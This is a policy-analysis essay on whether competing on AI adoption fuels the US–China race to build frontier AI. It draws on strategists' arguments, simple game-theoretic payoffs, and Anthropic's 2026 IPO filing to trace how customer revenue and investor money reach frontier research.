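# Does competing on AI adoption fuel the race to build frontier AI?

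## What is the difference between competing on AI adoption and racing to AGI?

Strategists in Washington disagree about what the United States and China are competing for in artificial intelligence (AI). Many think the goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and expect the country that builds it first to win. Others think the advantage will go to the country whose firms, hospitals, armed forces and trading partners use AI the most, whoever invents it. They recommend an adoption strategy, a national policy that seeks advantage from wide use of AI at home and abroad rather than from being first to AGI.

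Competing on AI adoption may not be an alternative to racing to AGI, though advocates often present it as one. Many of the companies that sell AI to ordinary customers are also trying to build AGI, and they use the same kinds of chips for both.

Official American policy combines both kinds of competition. The Trump administration's July 2025 action plan was titled "Winning the AI Race", and Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticises it for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. The same plan identifies slow adoption as the key bottleneck, as the political scientist Jeffrey Ding points out in the South China Morning Post interview *China vs. USA* (2026). But Ding compares the plan's adoption measures to treating a sprained ankle while the patient bleeds to death.

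### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes quickly. Graylin reports in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a 2026 essay for the Asia Society, that small models from Alibaba's Qwen family now run on an iPhone and perform about as well as frontier models did a year earlier.

Developers are in a frontier race when they spend money and release models faster than they otherwise would in order to have the most capable model. They don't have to believe in AGI to do this. Developers racing to AGI think the race has an end, but two companies can keep outdoing each other's models to win sales for as long as customers care which is better. A policy that has nothing to do with AGI could therefore still intensify the frontier race.

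Training builds or improves a model, and inference runs it to produce answers. Both need compute, meaning chips and time on them. According to an estimate in Foreign Affairs, American firms control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies around ten per cent. The American firms can use this compute both to train larger models and to handle their customers' requests. A developer's research compute is the part it uses for training, experiments and internal work rather than for serving customers.

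An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are publicly available. An AI stack is the set of layers that suppliers sell together so a buyer can run AI: chips and data centres, data, models, security and applications.

AGI has no definition as settled as these. Webster's *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (2025) equates it with human-level intelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, is much stricter, requiring a system at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the American think tank RAND, requires that AGI can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic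 and military relevance. A country might meet one of these definitions years before it meets another. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) complains that no two companies mean the same thing by a "smart" machine, whereas anyone could check whether a man had stood on the moon.

### The case for adoption

Ding's RAND paper *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) contrasts the two strategies most directly. He thinks the United States is preparing for the wrong race. National security circles expect a sprint to the first AGI that ends within a few years, while Ding expects a marathon in which each country spreads AI through its economy. He told the South China Morning Post that it would last decades and have no obvious finish line.

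The metaphor rests on a theory of how technology changes the balance of power. The theory starts from general-purpose technologies, which nearly every sector can use, as with electricity. Because their uses are so broad, most of the gain comes from diffusion, which Ding defines in a podcast interview with ECIPE (2025), a trade-policy think tank in Brussels, as a technology's spread across a population of users. Diffusion is slow. By Ding's account, electrification raised American productivity only four decades after the first dynamo, because engineers first had to develop complementary inventions such as the steam turbine. In this theory, a country that completes the process gains long-run growth, which funds its military and diplomatic power.

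The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary of an older, rival theory, that historically a great power has risen through a near-monopoly on innovation in a few leading sectors. Ding counters that steel, electricity, chemicals and automobiles made the American economy the world's largest even though American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations, according to a New Yorker article reproduced on Princeton University Press's page for his book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. If being first was a poor predictor of a country's rise then, he sees little reason to organise national policy around it now.

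Ding therefore wants governments to measure diffusion capacity, a country's ability to carry an invention from its leading laboratories to a medium-sized firm in Qinghai or Iowa. The usual indicators (research spending, highly cited papers, the rank of the best universities) measure the capacity to innovate. The choice of measure matters a good deal for how one sees China, but even people who agree that adoption decides the contest can disagree about who is winning. Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, his testimony to the Senate intelligence committee, concluded that China's diffusion capacity left it far from being a science and technology superpower. Two and a half years later, Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) used a similar measure, deployment at scale, and suggested that China may be years ahead.

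Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of RAND made a broader argument in Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. In their own summary of it, Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races with China:

1. to innovate, which they identify with the race for AGI;
2. to build AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies;
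3. to build it into the economy while managing the disruption;
4. to supply the chips, data centres, data and technical standards on which the rest of the world runs AI;
5. the "race to the bottom", in which both sides cut corners on safety, and which they want everyone to avoid.

They think the United States has a narrow lead in innovation and a much less secure position elsewhere. They reason that if frontier models become easy to obtain, victory depends on who uses them best.

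Kahl and Mitre, however, give different advice from Ding. They want the government to ensure that frontier laboratories have massive computing power, top talent and plenty of energy, and to promote adoption as well. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, by the consultancy American Global Strategies, likewise calls for pursuing innovation and global adoption at the same time. Some strategists, then, want to shift effort away from the frontier race, while others want to add an adoption effort to it. Governments that follow the second approach support the frontier race deliberately, so the resulting spending should not be attributed to adoption. Whether competing on adoption fuels the race is a more interesting question when a government does not intend to support the race.

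### Why the sprint might matter more

Those who favour the sprint to AGI answer Ding's history by saying that no earlier technology could have ended the contest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct their argument in order to oppose it. It centres on a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to take control over everyone else, by force if necessary. It assumes that developers can build AGI soon, that sole control of it confers a decisive advantage, that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is racing or soon will. Many who hold this view also expect AI to speed up AI research, so that a small lead grows into a large one. In 2024, a congressional commission on China accepted enough of this argument to recommend a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

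If all four assumptions hold, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate with example payoffs. If both countries hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Racing gives a country the higher payoff whatever its rival does (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 0), so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. Under these assumptions, an adoption strategy looks naive, because forty years of gradual adoption, as with electrification, wouldn't help a country that lost its independence in year five.

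Graylin denies that there is any threshold at which AI confers lasting dominance, and notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years. He estimates that the gap between American and Chinese frontier models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, and that recent Chinese models come within a few per cent of the American ones at about a tenth of the price. He argues that when a good is that cheap and abundant, the advantage passes to whoever deploys it best.

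These figures support his argument less than he suggests. They describe models now on sale, while the sprinters are worried about a system that does not yet exist. A two-month lead doesn't refute the sprinters either, because two months at the right moment might be enough if AI comes to accelerate its own development. The disagreement depends on whether AGI would be a discontinuous change from existing AI. Abraham and colleagues define it as one, whereas Ding's analogy with electricity assumes continuous change, and evidence from today's market can't easily settle which is right. Ding's theory also explains how a country becomes strong through growth over decades, so it is much less useful for understanding a weapon that might arrive suddenly.

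Webster, of the Atlantic Council, hedges against this uncertainty. He favours the marathon for now, because when he wrote in August 2025 he thought AGI was unlikely in the near term, but he would keep the ability to switch. He suggests preparations that include groundwork for a huge data-centre campus directed at AGI. A rival that saw this campus being built might find it hard to tell that its builder still favoured the marathon.

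### Aims, effects and control

The alternative that Ding's contrast seems to offer depends on the claim that a country can pursue an adoption strategy without thereby pursuing or speeding up a race to AGI. We can call this the separation claim. People who make it may mean any of three things.

- *Aims*: a country that seeks wide use of AI wants something different from a country that seeks to be first to AGI.
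- *Effects*: pursuing wide use does not advance frontier development or make rivals spend more on it.
- *Control*: a government can promote wide use and restrain frontier development at the same time.

It is easy to accept that competing on AI adoption and racing to AGI have different aims. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say a state races to AGI if the goal of getting there before others is what primarily drives its actions on frontier AI. A ministry that teaches machinists to use a chatbot is plainly not racing by that definition. But the definition doesn't cover side effects, so people could agree on the motives and still disagree about whether competing on adoption fuels the race to build frontier AI.

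Suppose a government with no interest in AGI gives small manufacturers $1 billion in vouchers to buy AI services, purely to raise their productivity. The manufacturers spend the vouchers with the leading developers, who put a fifth of the money, $200 million, into training their next models. A few years later, a minister proposes a limit on the largest training runs. The manufacturers now depend on these developers and look forward to better models, so they join them in opposing the limit, and it fails. In this example, the government's aim was different from that of a government racing to AGI, but the claims about effects and control are both false.

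Whether adoption encourages frontier development is also a separate question from whether a government can control that development. A government might accept that revenue from adoption encourages developers to build bigger models, and still succeed in limiting training runs. Or its firms might use only free, older models and send frontier laboratories hardly any money, while the government has no legal power over those laboratories because they are in another country.

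Governments and the firms that carry out their policies have different aims. In China, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, policymakers and the industry as a whole concentrate on efficiency, adoption and integration, while individual companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about reaching AGI. Ding's contrast between marathon and sprint is about national aims, so even if it is sound, it can leave the questions of effects and control open.

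### Five instruments of adoption policy

Policies to promote AI adoption vary widely, and some send public money to frontier labs much more directly than others.

Ding prefers building skills and institutional capacity through education that widens the pool of people able to apply AI, common standards, and ties between universities and industry. He writes in his book that "it is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter", a line O'Reilly quotes with approval. Kahl and Mitre's retraining programmes for displaced workers are the same kind of policy. Spending on these policies goes first to colleges, instructors and public agencies. Developers see a return only later, if the people who have learned to use AI buy more of it.

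Buying AI services is far more direct, because the government becomes a customer. Kahl and Mitre complain that American security agencies buy slowly and don't get early access to the latest models. Their remedy would have the state buy frontier models, whereas a tax office sorting letters could use an older, cheaper model.

Competing on adoption also includes exporting AI stacks. Culbreth (2026) observes in *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* that much of the American discussion of diffusion concerns other countries, both allies who adopt American stacks and competitors subject to export controls. The federal American AI Exports Program exists to promote such sales. Kahl and Mitre quote David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, as saying that America is winning if 80 per cent of the world uses the American stack. The case for hurrying rests on switching costs. Foundation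 for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* gives the example of Britain's 2020 ban on Huawei's 5G equipment, which cost $650 million and will take seven years to carry out. If early customers stay that long, rivals have good reason to want them first, which is one way an adoption strategy starts to look like a race of its own.

Infrastructure building, meaning data centres and the power stations and grids that serve them, is the hardest of the five to classify. Webster thinks a sprint to AGI would produce enormous training campuses, built as fast as the electricity supply allows, whereas a marathon of adoption would produce smaller sites for inference, close to users. The smaller sites could draw on solar power because demand peaks in working hours. This distinction is useful only if builders follow it, and much actual policy applies before anyone decides which kind of site to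 build. CSIS's *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious About the AI Adoption* credits the Trump administration with a "build-first" approach that eases shortages of chips, energy and spectrum, but a new power line can supply either kind of site.

Governments might support open-weight models to avoid enriching frontier laboratories, since downloads are free, or simply because this support increases adoption. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* finds that low prices and easy access draw many countries to Chinese open models despite warnings about their risks. Graylin counts more than 700 million downloads of Qwen and over 180,000 models that others have built from it. But he also explains that Alibaba released Qwen openly to attract customers to its cloud business, so the free model still brings in some revenue. A free model that is nearly as good as the best may also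 push the companies selling the best models to get further ahead.

### What would count as fuelling the race

An adoption policy fuels the frontier race if it increases frontier spending or the pressure to match rivals. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the policy, so its effect is easy to misjudge. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned $650 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to Brookings. Adoption has grown alongside such budgets, but that proves little about the effect of policy, because better models would raise both even without government involvement.

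The policy's effect depends on additionality, the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the policy. In the voucher example, suppose the manufacturers would have bought 70 per cent of those services with their own money. The vouchers then add $300 million in sales instead of $1 billion, and if one fifth of that reaches the frontier, the gain there is $60 million instead of $200 million. If investors would have paid for the next training run anyway, the vouchers might add nothing and only save them money. The effect could even be negative for a while, because chips used to serve manufacturers can't train models at the same time.

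Pressure is harder to count than spending, and the model by Abraham and colleagues helps to pin it down. Two countries each choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less weight to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. It receives a payoff *A*, which includes the gains from adoption as well as development, and the other receives *B*, which it earns by adopting what its rival has built. Suppose that accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by *q*. The expected benefit of accelerating is then

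*q* × (*A* − *B*),

and the country weighs this against the extra risk.

Adoption policy can raise or lower this quantity. It should calm the race if it makes second place more comfortable, and intensify it if it raises the prize for first place. Ding's history suggests that a country with excellent diffusion capacity does well even when it comes second. If *q* is 0.2, *A* is 10 and *B* is 8, acceleration is worth only 0.4. If instead the winner takes the export markets and switching costs keep rivals out, *B* might fall to 4, and acceleration would be worth 1.2. These numbers are invented, and the model is severely simplified because it rules out both a tie and the possibility that nobody succeeds.

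Evidence that the policy increased frontier spending would be money or research compute that went to frontier work only because of the policy. Evidence that it put pressure on rivals would be a rival government or developer that raised its budget, brought a release forward or shortened its safety tests only because of the policy.

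## How does customers' money reach frontier research?

The voucher example assumed that developers put a fifth of what customers pay them into training their next models, but that fraction was invented. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides better figures. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, filed this prospectus on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public.

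Anthropic is a useful example because it sells little besides the use of its models, so what its customers pay is money spent on adopting AI. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment-research profile of the company, reports that usage charges made up 79 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions 21 per cent. The company lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but about $72.4 billion of that came from accounting charges rather than research spending, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing*. The charges arose because debt that investors can convert into shares became more valuable as the company did.

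### Where a dollar of revenue goes

Anthropic reports its revenue, its total spending on compute and infrastructure, and its cost of revenue, which is what it pays to run Claude for paying customers. It doesn't report how much compute its researchers use. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates this by taking the total spending and subtracting the cost of serving paying customers and the most that free users could have cost. It counts the rest as training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. This estimate is a minimum, because free users may have cost less than the amount subtracted.

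The table lists these numbers alongside the company's spending on sales, marketing and partner fees, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. The figures in cents come from simple division.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Cents per dollar of revenue, 2025 and 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 100 and 100 | Filing |
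| Compute for all purposes | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 200 and 55 | Filing |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 88 and 15 | Filing |
| Sales, marketing and partner fees | $0.12 billion | $3.2 billion | 10 and 20 | Filing |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 10 and 4 | Estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 103 and 36 | Estimate |

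The rows overlap because total compute includes the serving and research rows, and sales and marketing appears to include the cost of free access.

Anthropic spent about 15 cents of each dollar customers paid on serving them in early 2026, down from 88 cents a year before. More efficient models explain part of this fall. Tom's Hardware suspects that a chip shortage also contributed, because Anthropic couldn't spend money serving requests it lacked the capacity to handle. Customers also get some of the savings through price cuts, which Anthropic estimates lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Sacra.

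Another 20 cents went on sales, marketing and fees to partners, and most of that was fees. Many businesses buy Claude through an account they already have with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. These sales brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion, and Hindustan Times reports that partner fees rose by $2.7 billion in a year. If the three cloud companies took nearly all of those fees, they kept roughly a third of what customers paid through them. After serving costs, Anthropic would then keep about 50 cents of each dollar from a hospital that buys Claude through its cloud account and about 85 cents from one that buys directly.

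The fee may still help fund the frontier race, however. All three cloud companies build or sell models that compete with Claude. When a customer buys Claude through Google's marketplace, some of the money goes to Google, which develops its own frontier model, Gemini.

After serving costs, marketing and fees, Anthropic had about 66 cents left of each dollar it took in. It spent at least 36 cents on research compute and about 34 cents on everything else, including staff and their share awards. The 34 cents is calculated from its operating loss of $693 million. Anthropic therefore spent about $1.04 for each dollar of revenue.

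Anthropic rents nearly all the compute in these figures. Its capital spending for the half-year was only $482 million (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Renting makes the figures easier to interpret than those of a company that builds its own data centres, because Anthropic records rent as a cost in the period when it uses the chips.

### From research compute to the next model

The 36 cents pay for failed experiments, smaller models and Anthropic employees' use of Claude at work, as well as for large training runs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI spending, estimates the cost of final training runs separately from research and development as a whole. It also assumes that developers use the research compute for a model several months before they release it. So when a law firm paid for Claude in March 2026, that month's research was for a model the firm could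 not yet buy.

Some of what Tom's Hardware counts as internal use is surely office overhead, but much of the work at an AI developer is writing code and running experiments, which Claude can help with. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI increasingly does the work of improving AI. When Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November, it warned that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress attributable to AI, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. If so, a good deal of the internal use is effectively frontier research.

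### What the extra revenue added

Research compute fell from about $1.03 to 36 cents per dollar of revenue within a year. It would be easy to conclude that customers' money was becoming less important to frontier research, or that Anthropic was turning into an ordinary software company. But the research budget itself grew almost fivefold. For each dollar of added revenue, research compute rose by

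(5.93 − 1.20) ÷ (16.29 − 1.16) = 4.73 ÷ 15.13 ≈ $0.31.

The ratio fell because it began so high. In early 2025, Anthropic spent more on research compute than it received from all its customers, and investors made up the difference. Revenue then grew faster than research spending.

The 31 cents are a correlation. They measure the effect of revenue on research only if research compute would have stayed at $1.20 billion had revenue stayed at $1.16 billion. We have data for only two half-years, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly. Research also affects revenue, because research in 2025 produced the models that customers paid for in 2026. And investors who became more enthusiastic about AI might have funded more research whatever customers did, and more salespeople to bring in revenue.

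Timing is the most serious problem with the causal reading. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it would have ordered the chips it used in the first half of 2026 between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives its 2024 revenue as $386 million. That could not have paid for half a year of research compute at $5.93 billion, so Anthropic was ordering for the customers it expected to have.

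Anthropic acknowledges this in the filing, writing that its compute "did not fluctuate with in-period demand". If customers had unexpectedly bought another $1 billion of Claude in the spring of 2026, Anthropic would have had the same long-term contracts and nearly the same chips. It would have had to serve the extra requests from a shared pool that was already too small, perhaps by temporarily taking chips from its researchers.

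Forecasting errors are expensive under this arrangement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast early in 2026 that the company could go bankrupt if growth came a year late, or if revenue grew fivefold in a year when it had planned for tenfold. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* describes the same risk in the contracts Anthropic has signed since. Anthropic signed them expecting continued growth, and needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup their cost.

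Adoption policy can therefore affect research before anyone spends any money under it. A ten-year programme to put AI into every public hospital would give developers a reason to order more chips now. A surprise one-off voucher scheme would do much less, even if it produced the same sales in its first year, because developers would already have fixed most of their computing capacity for that year.

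In the third quarter of 2026, however, demand exceeded the capacity Anthropic had ordered, and it rented more at short notice. Rijo reports that revenue reached $16.96 billion, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which costs considerably more than compute under its long contracts, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Current demand can evidently raise spending within months if the company will pay the higher price.

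By Sacra's figures, Anthropic's total compute bill rose by about 32 cents for each added dollar of revenue between the first and second quarters, and by about 80 cents between the second and third. These amounts cover compute for every purpose, so they are not comparable with the 31 cents for research. Much of the short-term capacity presumably went to customers, but renting chips for customers can free other chips for research. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its chips between the two.

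At 31 cents per dollar, the $300 million in added sales in the voucher example would raise research compute by about $93 million, rather than the $60 million estimated with the invented share of one fifth. That is a reasonable guess if the developer expects the sales and research keeps pace with revenue as it did between 2025 and 2026. If the sales come as a surprise, the effect on research in the same half-year could be close to zero. The $300 million is also small for a company of this size, at less than one per cent of what Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026.

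Vouchers for small manufacturers would not add to its main source of income either. About 11,900 customers that each spend at least $100,000 a year provided 74 per cent of its revenue in the year to September, and some 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. A policy that leads a few large organisations to use AI for much more of their work could bring frontier developers more money than one that introduces AI to a million small firms. Ding's kind of diffusion, which is meant to reach the medium-sized firm in Iowa, may therefore be among the weaker ways of funding frontier research.

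### OpenAI, Google and Meta

The split between research and serving is much harder to establish at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. OpenAI has postponed its stock-market listing until 2027, so it has no public prospectus to compare with Anthropic's. Its 2025 accounts became public through reporting by the writer Ed Zitron that the Financial Times verified. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. OpenAI thus spent about $2.60 for each dollar it earned, which is much closer to Anthropic's $2.84 in the first half of 2025 than to Anthropic's figure a year later.

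AI Central's *Race to a Trillion* summarizes confidential investor documents that the Wall Street Journal published in April 2026. According to that summary, inference cost more than half of revenue at both companies. If that held for OpenAI in 2025, serving its models cost at least $6.5 billion, leaving at most about $27 billion for research, staff, marketing and everything else.

Payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier, narrow the range a little. They totalled roughly $16 billion, almost half of all OpenAI's costs, and included about 81 per cent of its cost of revenue. If the cost of revenue was between $6.5 billion and $8 billion, Microsoft received about $5 billion to $6.5 billion of it, and another $10 billion or so under other headings. That $10 billion was probably for research compute. But most of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users paid nothing, and OpenAI might have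 counted the cost of serving them outside its cost of revenue, as Anthropic appears to. This very rough estimate would therefore put OpenAI's spending on research compute below its revenue but of the same order.

Both ratios can go out of date within months. According to the April documents, Anthropic was spending over half its revenue on inference, while the S-1 implies that it spent 15 per cent on serving paying customers in the first half of the same year. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. The share OpenAI spends on serving may therefore have fallen as well.

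OpenAI appears to plan its spending ahead of its customers' payments. It projected $121 billion of compute spending in 2028, a year in which it expected to lose $85 billion. Anthropic expected its training costs to peak at about $30 billion over the same period. Customers may still matter to both companies, because their future payments make such plans look affordable. But frontier developers don't spend a fixed share of revenue on research, and a policymaker who applied Anthropic's 36 cents to the whole industry would be badly wrong about OpenAI.

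Google and Meta can pay for frontier models out of profits from other businesses, mainly advertising, so neither has needed paying AI customers to start a training run. When a government ministry buys Gemini, Google could spend the money on research, but the sum is small compared with what advertisers pay, and Google would probably have trained the next Gemini anyway. For such companies, adoption matters more as a reason to invest than as a source of money, because a better model is worth more to them in a larger market.

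The biggest technology companies have less money to spare than they did, though. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* finds that capital spending now exceeds cash flow from operations at Google, Meta, Amazon and Oracle, for the first time in Google's 22 years as a public company. In 2025, defenders of the AI boom could still say that the biggest companies were funding it from their own earnings. Much of the spending is on data centres that serve other firms, including Anthropic, so it is a poor measure of frontier research. But a company that has to raise outside capital must persuade those who provide it that the investment will pay off, and growing AI revenue helps it do that. Money from AI customers probably matters more to Google's and Meta's plans than it did a year earlier, even if advertising still covers most of their costs.

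### Does revenue only replace investors' money?

These figures could all be right without revenue adding anything to research. Investors were willing to pay for Anthropic's research when it had almost no customers. Its revenue in 2023 was $41 million, while Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts its compute spending that year at $433 million, more than ten times as much. If investors would have kept paying, revenue has only saved Anthropic from selling them more shares.

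The first half of 2026 fits this objection fairly well. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion over its lifetime and still had $131 billion on hand. At its rate of spending then, that would have covered about eleven years of research compute. Its operations also brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used, although NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* reports that this partly reflected the timing of customer payments and bills. A company in that position is short of chips rather than money, so another billion dollars from customers would most likely have gone unspent.

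But Anthropic has raised more from investors as its revenue has grown, whereas one would expect it to raise less if revenue were replacing their money. According to Sacra, it raised $13 billion in September 2025, $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion in May. In November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed its public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total, though existing shareholders may have received part of it. Perhaps the revenue attracted the investment, or perhaps both followed from better models. Under either explanation, customers are not simply taking over investors' share of a fixed research budget.

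The eleven-year figure is also misleading because it holds research spending at its early-2026 level and leaves out Anthropic's other bills. Anthropic's contracts, almost all for compute, require it to pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months from 30 September 2026. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Without customers or proceeds from the share sale, it could have made payments at that rate for about two years. After that, its research would depend on revenue or on investors who still expect revenue.

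I think this year's sales have little effect on this year's research, and that the sales that developers expect two or three years from now have considerably more.

Even when revenue replaces investors' money, customers' spending can still add to frontier research, because the investors may use the money they kept to buy shares in another AI developer, possibly one those customers have never dealt with. The spending doesn't add to frontier research if the investors buy shares in, say, a shoe manufacturer instead.

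## Would investors fund frontier models without wide adoption?

AI developers had investors long before they had many customers. If investors fund frontier models because of what they expect AI to become, a policy that brings today's models into hospitals and factories may add little to frontier spending.

The venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital estimates the annual AI revenue needed to justify the industry's chip purchases. It doubles Nvidia's annual data-centre sales to include buildings and power, then doubles the result to leave a profit margin for the companies that use the chips. The estimate was $600 billion in 2024 and about $840 billion a year later, according to the firm's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* (2025). OpenAI, which then took most of the industry's revenue, had only recently passed $10 billion a year.

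### Four years of investment and revenue

The table below lists the implied cost of data centres, which is half of each Sequoia total, alongside investments in Anthropic. The $650 billion is Brookings' figure for four companies' plans. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) gives Anthropic's annual revenue, and The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for U.S. IPO Amid Race for Public Market Capital* (2026) gives its valuations in February and May 2026.

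| When | Investment or spending | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Amazon and Google agree to invest $6 billion in Anthropic | $41 million for the year |
| 2024 | Data-centre spending heads for about $300 billion a year | $386 million for the year |
| 2025 | Data-centre spending heads for about $420 billion a year; Anthropic raises $13 billion in September | $4.59 billion for the year |
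| February 2026 | Anthropic raises $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion; four technology companies plan $650 billion of capital spending for the year | $4.73 billion for the first quarter |
| May 2026 | Anthropic raises $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion | $11.56 billion for the second quarter |
| November 2026 | Anthropic sells shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion | $16.96 billion for the third quarter |

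Anthropic's customers paid it $41 million in 2023, far too little to finance a $6 billion investment. Its operating loss then grew from $2.98 billion in 2024 to $8.06 billion in 2025, and investors offered still more money.

But the order of events doesn't show why they paid. They may have expected adoption to follow, as railway shareholders expect passengers when they pay for track. Most people who invest in AI for profit need somebody to use it eventually. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, the prospectus in effect puts Anthropic's potential market at $40 trillion, the value of all the work that knowledge workers did worldwide in 2025. Investors who accept that figure are making a very large bet on adoption.

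The objection still partly holds for adoption policy. An investor who already expects AI to do most office work by 2035 won't change that view because a government gives vouchers to small manufacturers. Other backers may be willing to fund a laboratory for a long time without customers. Sequoia Capital compares AI laboratories to sports teams, each backed by a very rich company or individual, and owners of sports teams often accept losses.

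### How usage affects the price of money

What investors pay appears to depend heavily on news about present customers, which it shouldn't if they cared only about the distant future. February's valuation of $380 billion was about 20 times Anthropic's annualised revenue for that quarter. In May, Anthropic (2026) announced a valuation of $965 billion and annualised revenue of more than $47 billion, again a ratio of about 20.

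The November price valued Anthropic at about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. This is based on a valuation of $1.5 trillion, including employees' options and restricted shares, from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The multiple is about 16 if only outstanding shares are counted, as in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

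Three observations can't establish a rule, and better models could have raised both customers' spending and investors' hopes. Still, the valuation and the revenue both rose nearly fourfold in nine months, which suggests that investors were paying attention to customers. Slower growth also affected Anthropic's valuation in prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes such as a company's value. Mowshowitz says it fell by about 4 per cent on reports that the company's revenue had grown "only" 45 per cent in a quarter. He thinks the drop was small because traders already knew the company had had a rough patch.

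A higher valuation lets a company raise the same money by selling a smaller stake. Investors received about 6.7 per cent of Anthropic for the $65 billion it raised in May. At February's valuation, they would have received about 17 per cent.

In this way, the vouchers in the earlier example could also help fund frontier models. At 20 times revenue, $300 million in added annual sales would raise Anthropic's valuation by $6 billion. That increase would be only 0.4 per cent of a $1.5 trillion valuation, and it would not give the company $6 billion to spend on research. Investors pay such multiples only for revenue that they expect to last and grow, so a one-off scheme would add much less.

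The terms of some of Anthropic's debt depend on its revenue from customers. Under a March 2026 deal, it may issue up to $42 billion in convertible notes to the chip supplier Broadcom to cover lease payments. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) reports that the notes carry 9 per cent interest, which rises to 13 per cent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. If Anthropic had issued all the notes, missing the conditions would cost it another $1.7 billion a year in interest. It would also let Broadcom convert the notes into shares at 85 per cent of the market price.

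Usage affected the size of Anthropic's compute orders too. In 2025, its coding tool, Claude Code, became so popular that the company ran short of chips, limited free use and raised some prices. Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion* describes how this shortage led the company to sign a rapid series of deals with cloud companies, chipmakers, data-centre startups and former cryptocurrency miners. Anthropic expects to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing power this year and aims to double that next year.

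This is the most direct evidence that adoption adds to frontier capacity, because the orders followed the demand and Anthropic uses the same pool of chips for research. We can't tell from this how much Anthropic would have ordered for research alone, but it would have ordered some, because it told investors that remaining at the frontier depends on securing enough compute for "all our workloads".

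### Suppliers that are also shareholders

Some of the money invested in AI developers comes from companies that sell to them. After Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic in 2023, Anthropic spent much of the money on their cloud services, according to Muppidi and Huang. Critics call this circular financing.

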